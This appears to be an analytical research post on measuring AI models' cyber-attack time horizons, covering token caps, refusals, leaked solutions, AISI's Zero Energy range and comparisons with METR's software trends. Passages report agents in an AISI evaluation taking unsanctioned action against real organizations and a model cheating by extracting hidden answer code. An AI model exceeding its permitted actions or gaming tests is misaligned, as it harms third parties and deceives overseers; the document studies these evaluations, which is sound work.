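A fixed token cap probably understates models' rate of improvement as well as their ability, because AISI and Irregular found that newer models gained more from extra tokens. If every model's horizon rose by the same factor, the cap would lower the whole trend line without changing the doubling time. Until late 2025, many models stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens rarely helped. AISI's chart of progress on "The Last Ones" shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply after a million tokens.

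Suppose a budget of 50 million tokens would have doubled the horizon of the best model of late 2024, but made the best horizon of February 2026 seven times as long. Capped horizons, doubling every 4.7 months, grew about 11-fold over those 16 months. With the larger budget they would have grown 37-fold, a doubling time of 3.1 months. This figure is only an illustration, because the twofold gain is a guess and the sevenfold gain comes from AISI's figures for mid-2026. Still, the gap between 3.1 and 4.7 months is larger than the error AISI found by leaving out single models.

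The amount of work a model does per token also varies. If a new model solves the same tasks with half as many tokens, more of its attempts finish within the cap and its horizon rises, even though it can't do anything new. AISI's trend therefore combines gains in token efficiency, which make models cheaper to run, with gains in the ability to carry out longer attacks.

If AISI raised the cap only for new models, their results would not be comparable with those of old models. AISI would have to rerun the old models too, if it still had access to them, and it would still need longer tasks for the new ones.

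### Budgets based on human cost

Another option is to fix the budget as a share of what a human expert would cost. If an expert earns w dollars an hour and a task takes t hours, the model may spend

budget = s · w · t

where s is the chosen share. Longer tasks then get larger budgets.

A fixed token cap is a smaller fraction of the human cost on longer tasks. Help Net Security gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy as 73.1 million tokens and $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, AISI's cap is worth $5.75, which an expert paid $100 an hour earns in about three and a half minutes. The cap therefore matches the human cost of a task of that length, but is only 0.5% of the human cost of a 12-hour task. This probably makes success rates fall faster with task length than they otherwise would, and it holds back the models with the longest horizons most.

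With a share of 10%, the budget for a 12-hour task would be $120, or about 52 million tokens, close to the limit AISI used with Irregular. Tasks shorter than about 35 minutes would get a smaller budget than they do now. The results would also show how long a task an attacker could give to an AI for a tenth of the price of hiring someone.

The method also has disadvantages. It uses the estimated human time both to set the model's budget and to measure the task's difficulty, so an overestimate makes a task look harder while also giving the model more money to solve it. Horizons would rise whenever a company cut its prices. AISI would also reach the end of its scale even sooner, because the budgets for the longest tasks would increase the most.

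Researchers would also have to decide whether a model may use its token budget for several short attempts instead of one long one. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If attempts are independent, seven short ones also give a 30% chance of at least one success and use at most 14 million tokens. But if most of the tasks can't be done in 2 million tokens, repeating short attempts won't solve those tasks. Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, accounts for this by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that would fail anyway.

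### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on how much work people put into its scaffold. In the competition behind *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, one team spent about 500 hours building its agent and another spent 17. AISI once gained nearly 10 percentage points from such work. If a gain of about that size took a model from 50% to 60%, its horizon would grow by about 60% on a curve with a slope of 0.6, which is as much as AISI's February trend grows in three months. Giving every model a better scaffold would have little effect on the doubling time. But if researchers improve their scaffold over the years and don't retest old models with it, the trend will be too steep.

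Extra attempts don't raise a horizon if researchers average the results, as AISI does. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also averages three runs of each *Cybench* challenge, although it allows three guesses at the flag in each run. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is a much looser standard, since three independent attempts raise a 50% chance of success to 87.5%. Averaging measures how reliable a model is, while counting any success is closer to measuring what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly without being caught.

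### Refusals

A model that refuses to help with a hacking task fails it, even if it could have completed it. AISI disabled the safeguards on the models it tested on Zero Energy, but its post on doubling times doesn't mention refusals. Peters paid for ordinary access to most of his models and doesn't list refusals among his study's limitations.

Even a few refusals would shorten measured horizons, especially at 80% reliability. If a model refuses 10% of tasks at random and otherwise follows a curve with a slope of 0.6, it must solve 89% of the tasks it accepts to succeed 80% of the time overall. This cuts its 80% horizon by 55%, while its 50% horizon falls by 23%. If developers make newer models refuse more often, measured horizons will grow more slowly than the models' abilities.

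### Leaked solutions

Leaked solutions have the opposite effect. If they raised a model's score from 50% to 64%, about the largest gain in the research Peters cites, its horizon would nearly double. A model can also look up answers during the test, as Peters found before he restricted network access. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) cites Milner and colleagues, who read agents' logs to separate real exploitation from answers the agents found exposed or looked up. It also describes CTFusion, which uses live competitions because their solutions are less likely to have been published.

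Keeping tasks private may not stop models from improving at CTF challenges by learning how such challenges are usually built. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect.

Leaked answers probably affect Peters's and Lyptus's trends more than AISI's, because Peters and Lyptus used public benchmarks while AISI keeps its suite private (though it adapted some tasks from public competitions). If leaks were driving the recent growth, we'd expect the public benchmarks to show the faster trend. But AISI found a shorter doubling time (4.7 months) than Lyptus did (5.7 months). This suggests that models haven't simply been memorizing the answers, although the trends' different starting dates weaken the comparison.

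## What happened when models completed the longest tasks?

By May 2026, the best models had almost stopped failing the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and always solved the sixth when AISI gave it more tokens. AISI can only just calculate a horizon for models this strong with the cap, and can't without it, because fitting the curve requires failures that show where success drops off.

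### A horizon with no upper limit

AISI's chart shows very wide upper error margins for both models, so their horizons are best read as lower bounds. Even the lower bound is weaker than a perfect record suggests. The following estimates assume that the success curve has a slope of 0.6, as in METR's early software data. They count each of the six tasks once, since repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. If each task took an expert 8 hours, a model with a 50% horizon of 13 hours would have a one-in-twenty chance of completing all six. If each took 12 hours, a model would need a 50% horizon of 20 hours to have the same chance. A 50% horizon much below 13 hours is therefore unlikely. But AISI reports 80% horizons, for which the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 3 to 4 hours.

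The six results don't set an upper bound on the models' time horizons, because a model with an 80% horizon of 400 hours would also have completed all six tasks. AISI notes that its tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

The best models still failed some tasks in the suite, but mostly not the longest ones. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The next best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 52.4% and 48.6%. If AISI used similar settings for both sets of results, most of GPT-5.5's failures must have been on tasks that take people less than eight hours.

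When a model fails some medium-length tasks and completes every long one, the fitted curve becomes very flat. It then falls below 80% at a short task length and reaches 50% only at an extremely long one, if at all. That could help explain why AISI's July estimate of the frontier 80% horizon under the cap was only about 2 hours. The pattern also suggests that human completion time no longer predicted which tasks the strongest models would find hard, as METR found on GPQA Diamond. Adding more tasks of eight to twelve hours would show whether the existing six were unusually easy for AI, but it wouldn't do much to fix the flat curve if they were typical.

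### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI already had two longer tests, its cyber ranges. Each starts after the attacker has gained access to a small, undefended network, and the agent must plan and carry out the rest of the attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

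The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

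Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and each succeeded in a little under half its attempts, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. It also shows that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, since the seven-step range went unsolved for longer than the 32-step one.

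Agents on the ranges could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the narrow suite. For "The Last Ones", AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used so far, with a band from the worst run to the best. AISI expects the models would have got further with a higher limit.

AISI doesn't calculate horizons from the ranges because it had only two of them. If "The Last Ones" counts as a single 20-hour task and the newer Mythos Preview's true success rate is 60%, the model's 50% horizon would be 27 hours on Ord's half-life model and 32 hours on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. But six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, which on the half-life model gives a horizon between 10 hours and more than 100. Even a precise estimate would apply to only one network, attacked with a much larger budget than AISI allows for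 its published horizons.

AISI also warned in its April evaluation of Mythos Preview that tests on ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish the strongest models or reveal trends. It planned to build hardened and defended networks instead.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The hardest was Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and whose network has separate corporate, management and research sections. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and must gain administrative control of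 the research section.

AISI planted a route of weaknesses leading to the goal in "The Last Ones", but not in Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another site's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

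Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's remaining run. OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI, both models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

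A perfect score also leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still complete twelve out of twelve runs about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run, so the success rates show that Astra is much better, but not how much better.

Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI intended, or than it would be elsewhere. The most important was probably a configuration mistake that let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake casts more doubt on whether the Astra models can break into such a network from outside than on the comparison between models.

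The range's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to attacks in progress. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. With them on, the test might have measured mostly refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

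Other conditions held the models back. AISI ran every attempt without internet access, and says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That seems right for this particular network, but the models might do worse on a network with people watching it.

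Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report gives running times and costs but no human expert time. Without one, Zero Energy can't be placed on the time-horizon scale. A good estimate would also be hard to get. For "The Last Ones", an expert can go through the 32 steps and guess how long each would take. Zero Energy had no list of steps, and if the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route, any estimate made before November would have been a guess about an attack that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

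### Longer tasks with timed experts

The most direct way to get a measurable horizon back is to write longer tasks and time people on them. This keeps the definition unchanged, so new results could go on the same chart as old ones. But the cost of timing experts grows with the horizon. Suppose AISI wanted 20 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three experts on every task. At $100 an hour, the experts' time alone would cost $240,000, and more if some failed and AISI had to replace them. If horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, raising the longest task from 12 hours to 40 would keep the horizon measurable for about eight more months. After that, task length and the cost per task would have to double every 4.7 months.

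The Straits Times reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, slightly longer than AISI's February doubling time. On that trend, a test twice as long as necessary when work started would be only just long enough when it was ready.

Containing the agents probably adds to the work of testing them, since stronger agents and longer attempts give AISI more to guard against. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It has since changed the security of its tests.

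Sharing the work of building cyber ranges might ease the shortage of suitable ones, which a speaker from AISI discussed in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, online by April 2025. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers an open set of several ranges, some with defences on the machines, and proposes using them to track capability over time. In its experiments, leading systems completed a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks, which suggests that future systems could still score higher. Researchers would need to know how long the tasks take humans before they could convert these scores into time horizons. Because the ranges are public, future models may also be trained on them.

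### Active defenders

Defenders could make tests harder without making them longer, and results from the security company Irregular suggest there is plenty of room to do so. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on single-skill challenges in both network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, or avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. On Zero Energy, where nobody was watching, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0%. If evasion had counted for more in that test, AISI might have found a much smaller gap between them.

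Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. Alias Robotics sells security products, so it has an interest in this result. Still, estimating a horizon requires success rates near the top of that range.

When a range has a defender, the score depends on the defender as well as the attacker. AISI would have to time human experts against the same defender and keep it unchanged for years to compare old and new models fairly. That defender would gradually become unrealistic as real ones improved, but updating it would make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Time may also be a worse measure of difficulty, because an expert might work slowly to avoid notice, which would make a task look longer without requiring more skill. I expect defended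 ranges to be more useful for comparing models than for producing a horizon in hours.

### Steps, tokens and cost

Researchers could also keep the existing tests and record how far an agent got, not just whether it succeeded. This works for "The Last Ones", where AISI can count the steps completed in a failed attempt. If AISI had a human time for each step, it could express progress in expert hours. But models are reaching the end of that range too, and counting steps only works when the designers know the route in advance. In an open network like Zero Energy, AISI could at most count milestones, such as gaining control of one section, and an agent that found an unexpected route might skip several.

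Token use can still distinguish models that solve every task. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 ran out of tokens in some or all of its attempts at one of the six longest tasks, while Mythos Preview never did. Researchers could therefore take a task of known human length and report the token limit at which each model solves it half the time. This number keeps falling as models improve, so the measure doesn't saturate. AISI could calculate it from runs with a high token limit, as it did in its work with Irregular, without writing new tasks.

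Cost can also differ between models with the same success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median cost per solve was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a 2.6-fold difference. Part of any such difference can come from pricing. Counting tokens avoids this problem but gives a token from a small, cheap model the same weight as one from a large, expensive model, so it makes sense to publish both costs and token counts.

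Neither measure shows whether a model could complete an attack longer than any in the test. For example, a model that solves a 12-hour task with a tenth of the tokens might still fail a 120-hour task, and the only way to find out is to test it on a task of that length.

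## Do general agent trends predict the cyber trend?

If general trends predicted the cyber trend, researchers could use software tests to track hacking ability after cyber suites run out of hard tasks. The evidence supports using general trends to predict the cyber trend's rate of growth, but not much else. In the best-matched comparison, software and hacking horizons have doubled at about the same pace since late 2024. But there is no reliable way to convert one horizon into the other, and Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend in hacking than in general ability.

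### Do software and hacking horizons grow at the same rate?

In May 2026 AISI compared its cyber trend with METR's software horizons. It fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for the leading models from OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) onwards. The software horizon doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months.

The gap between 4.2 and 4.7 months is small. Over 16 months, doubling every 4.2 months gives 14-fold growth, and doubling every 4.7 months gives 11-fold. The 4.2-month figure also lies within the range AISI got by leaving out one model at a time. METR's software trend has moved about twice as much, proportionally, when the tasks changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) added, removed and revised tasks, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.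 METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Other pairs of estimates agree less well.

| Models released | Reliability | Doubling time on METR's tasks | Doubling time on hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months | 9.8 months (Lyptus Research) |
| 2019 to the first half of 2025 | 50% | 6.8 months | 5 months (Peters) |
| Since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months | 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) |
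| Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 4.7 months (AISI) |

Peters found faster growth in hacking than METR had found in software, while Lyptus found slower growth. The estimates differ most for models released since 2024. At Lyptus's rate, horizons would grow about 18-fold in two years, compared with about 300-fold at METR's.

Token budgets could explain much of that disagreement. Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens per task, whereas METR wrote in 2025 that it gave models enough computing power for their performance to level off. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex with five times as many tokens, the model's hacking horizon more than tripled. If the larger budget had helped the newest models that much and the models of early 2024 not at all, Lyptus's doubling time would have been about 4 months instead of 5.7. This is an upper limit on the budget's effect, because some of the gain in the rerun came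 from second attempts.

AISI's comparison deserves the most weight because it uses the same starting point and reliability level for both trends. But its cyber suite caps the tokens models can use, and newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Without the cap, AISI might have found hacking horizons growing faster than software horizons.

### Why is METR's own figure 89 days?

METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) for models released since 2024. AISI interprets METR's data as showing a doubling time of 4.2 months, about 45% longer.

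The starting dates explain part of the difference. METR's shorter doubling time includes the jump from ordinary language models to reasoning models. On the enlarged suite, the 50% horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.6 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. AISI's trend starts with the first reasoning model, so it leaves out the jump from GPT-4o.

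METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons more than older models'. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, horizons would have doubled every 4.3 months in the second stretch. AISI published its reading after METR had made the correction and added several newer models.

For a comparison with AISI's cyber suite, 4.2 months is a better figure than 89 days, because the 89-day figure covers a period that includes a one-off change in how companies train models. The reliability level probably matters less, since METR has usually found similar trends at 50% and 80%.

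### Can a software horizon be converted into a hacking horizon?

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. Results for other models show that this roughly fourfold gap isn't a general measure of how much harder hacking is for AI than software work, so hacking horizons can't be estimated by dividing software horizons by four.

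| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on hacking tasks | METR horizon divided by hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 30 seconds (Lyptus Research) | 0.07 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | About 6 minutes (Peters) | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 25 minutes at 80% | 16 minutes at 80% (AISI) | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.2 hours (Lyptus Research) | 3.7 |

All the horizons are for a 50% success rate except Sonnet 4.5's 25 minutes, which assumes a success curve with a slope of 0.6. Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 122 minutes.

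The last three models came out within ten months of each other, yet the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 20. The relative difficulty of hacking can hardly have changed that much so quickly. The ratio more likely varies because each row uses a different hacking test.

The ratio is reversed for GPT-2. Only the shortest tasks affect its time-horizon estimate, and in Lyptus's set these are terminal commands, which a text predictor may sometimes complete from familiar patterns.

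Opus 4.6's ratio also depends on choices within each study. Its software horizon on METR's private tasks alone was 7 hours 11 minutes, which would reduce the ratio to 2.2. If a budget of 10 million tokens lengthened its hacking horizon as much as it lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's, that horizon would be about 10.8 hours, close to its software horizon on all of METR's tasks.

The human times aren't equivalent either. METR says the people it hires for software tasks have more experience than those it hires for cybersecurity tasks. Lyptus had ten security professionals calibrate its times. Many of the longest times are estimates, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

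Tests by a single organization remove some of these differences. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that by mid-2025 the best models completed over 40% of its software tasks that take an expert at least an hour. Their 50% horizon on its cyber tasks was also over an hour. AISI used expert estimates of human time for both. This rough comparison gives no sign that hacking was several times harder than software work.

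Even a well-measured ratio would go out of date if the two horizons grew at different rates. If software horizons double every Dₛ months and hacking horizons every D꜀ months, then after m months the ratio changes by a factor of

2^(m/Dₛ − m/D꜀)

The ratio would grow by about 23% in a year with AISI's doubling times of 4.2 and 4.7 months, and would quadruple with METR's 2.9 months and Lyptus's 5.7.

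The difference can also be expressed as a delay, with hacking about half a year behind software on these two tests. Opus 4.6's hacking horizon of 3.2 hours is close to the 3.6-hour software horizon listed for GPT-5 in METR's January table, and GPT-5 came out six months earlier. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the ratio, and a larger token budget could remove most of the delay.

### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the general trend too?

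AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its cyber trends. If hacking ability followed general ability, the same models should have been about as far above the trend on general tests.

Mythos Preview seems to have been only slightly ahead of the trend on METR's tasks. Adding it to AISI's fit shortened the software doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. If the fit included about ten earlier models spread evenly over the period, that change would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon roughly 40% above the trend line. This is about two months ahead of the trend, or one to three months allowing for rounding.

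Its 50% horizon is less informative. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put it at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are that long. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours two months earlier, so a doubling time of 4.2 months would predict about 17 hours. The measurement is consistent with both that prediction and a large jump.

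The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in May 2026 that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's separate index of cyber results, the model was about seven months ahead of trend. Together with METR's result, this suggests that Mythos Preview's hacking ability improved more than its general ability.

Some of that advantage may come from testing different versions. METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview, while the cyber results from AISI and Epoch AI include stronger ones. A fair comparison would use the same version in both kinds of test.

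GPT-5.5 offers less evidence. It was two to three months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, but in September 2026 METR's page still listed it as having no published time horizon.

### What about later models?

METR's horizons have become harder to use for this comparison. In June, METR (2026) started measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. With METR's standard scaffold, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is close to what cyber tests measure, so a model that improves at hacking could get a longer software horizon by cheating more successfully.

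METR has also turned towards tasks that matter for automating AI research. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, which included competing in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of conceptual arguments. Results like these give little evidence of whether Opus 5.5 was ahead of the older software trend.

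On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

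Epoch AI estimates that its index, another measure of the general trend, has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version and reports that its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% higher. If each point corresponded to the same number of horizon doublings in hacking, a 17% increase in speed would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 4.0 months.

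Hacking results over the same period look more dramatic, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. But a single range can make steady progress look sudden. If an attack has many steps that must all succeed, a moderate improvement at each step can take a model from almost never finishing to almost always finishing. So the Zero Energy results can't show how far GPT-6 Astra was above a trend in hacking ability.

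### Is general progress itself speeding up?

General progress may have accelerated enough to explain some of the jump in hacking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 and that METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

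Suppose hacking horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months until October 2025 and then began doubling twice as fast. By April 2026, they would have been about 2.4 times as long as the old trend predicted. A model with a horizon that long would seem to break the cyber trend even if nothing specific to hacking had changed.

The evidence for the acceleration is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism that too much was missing. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

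The trend also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, accepts that public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain. AISI's cyber trend uses models that companies have released or are about to release, so the public series is the closer match, and it provides weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration.

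### How independent are the two trends?

METR's "software" trend partly measures hacking, because its suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's tests therefore overlap with AISI's, so agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were separate.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of METR's result that comes from hacking tasks, D꜀ the doubling time on those tasks and Dₒ the doubling time on the others. If the overall horizon behaves like an average of the two on a logarithmic scale, its doubling time D satisfies

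1/D = s/D꜀ + (1 − s)/Dₒ

If hacking tasks supplied a quarter of the result and doubled every 4.7 months, while the other tasks doubled every 8 months, the overall doubling time would be 6.8 months, well above the 4.2 that AISI calculated. To get 4.2 months overall, the other tasks would have to double about every 4.1 months. A one-quarter overlap therefore couldn't have produced the agreement by itself.

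The more serious problem is that both organizations use nearly the same method. AISI adopted its approach to horizons from METR, and METR now runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI developed. Sharing Inspect probably has little effect on the results. When METR ran its old tasks on both systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes on Inspect and 56 minutes on METR's previous system, although two of the five models tested scored significantly higher on the previous system.

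Errors in the human times could matter more. Both suites rely on expert estimates for most of their longest tasks. If experts tend to overestimate by a margin that grows with task length, both horizons will appear to double too quickly, and the two trends will still agree. The match between 4.2 and 4.7 months is therefore good evidence that the rates are similar, but weaker evidence that either rate is correct.

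A better test would be to fit METR's hacking tasks separately from its other tasks, because the models, scaffolds and budgets would be the same for both. METR has published its data, so outsiders could try this, though the margins of error would be wide if only a few hacking tasks were near the newest models' horizons.

### How fast do horizons grow in other fields?

In July 2025, METR made a broader comparison using nine existing benchmarks and driving data. None of the benchmarks tested hacking. METR listed CVE-Bench, which Lyptus later used, among its ideas for future work.

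| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | 20 months |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. AISI's and Lyptus's doubling times for hacking, 4.7 and 5.7 months, both fall within the 2-to-6-month range for software and reasoning. We'd expect this, because hacking tests mostly involve reading code, writing commands and reasoning about the results.

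Horizons in different fields can grow at similar rates but differ in length. Computer-use horizons grew about as quickly as software horizons but were roughly two years behind. The driving result suggests that not every field keeps pace, although Tesla's system is a different kind of AI from the language models in the other tests.

METR made these estimates with limited data. For several benchmarks it had only an overall percentage score for each model, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and worked out which horizon would produce that score. This can make growth look too fast or too slow if the true slope differs. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this method gave faster growth than METR's fuller method. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for fields in which they expect progress soon, which would leave slower fields out of the comparison.

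### Why might the trends have a shared cause?

Finding a flaw in a program requires many of the skills needed to fix one. AISI describes software engineering as related to hacking but broader. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, using a terminal and recovering from errors should improve at both software engineering and hacking. It would also gain from the industry-wide developments that Peters thinks drive both the general and cyber trends.

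The timing supports him. Software horizons rose quickly when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and hacking horizons seem to have started growing faster at about the same time. Companies introduced these models as general problem solvers, so the new training method is a simpler explanation for both changes than two unrelated advances.

In December 2025, AISI cited outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed models in general. It later found a similar lag in hacking, of four to seven months. If hacking ability depended mostly on special training at a few leading companies, open-weight models would probably be further behind in hacking than in other work. The two lags come from different models and dates, so this evidence is only suggestive.

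### Why might hacking follow its own trend?

Hacking challenges are unusually easy to score automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Newsroom America explains that this method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AI could therefore improve faster at hacking than at general work that depends on judgement, even if it improves at hacking and programming at the same rate.

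In that case, METR's older software trend would predict the hacking trend well mainly because its tasks are also scored automatically. A general trend that gave more weight to open-ended work might predict it badly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. His evidence includes OpenAI's internal research tasks, where he finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

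OpenAI's figures support Naam more clearly on the level of ability than on its growth. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates imply a 50% horizon of under four hours, far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. But on a curve with a slope of 0.6, the gains amount to about two doublings of the horizon in roughly eight months, close to the rate on METR's tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the improvement may not come only from better models.

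In the same figures, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If success rates can differ that much between two kinds of work at a single company, a general average may be a poor predictor of ability in a specialized skill such as exploiting memory errors.

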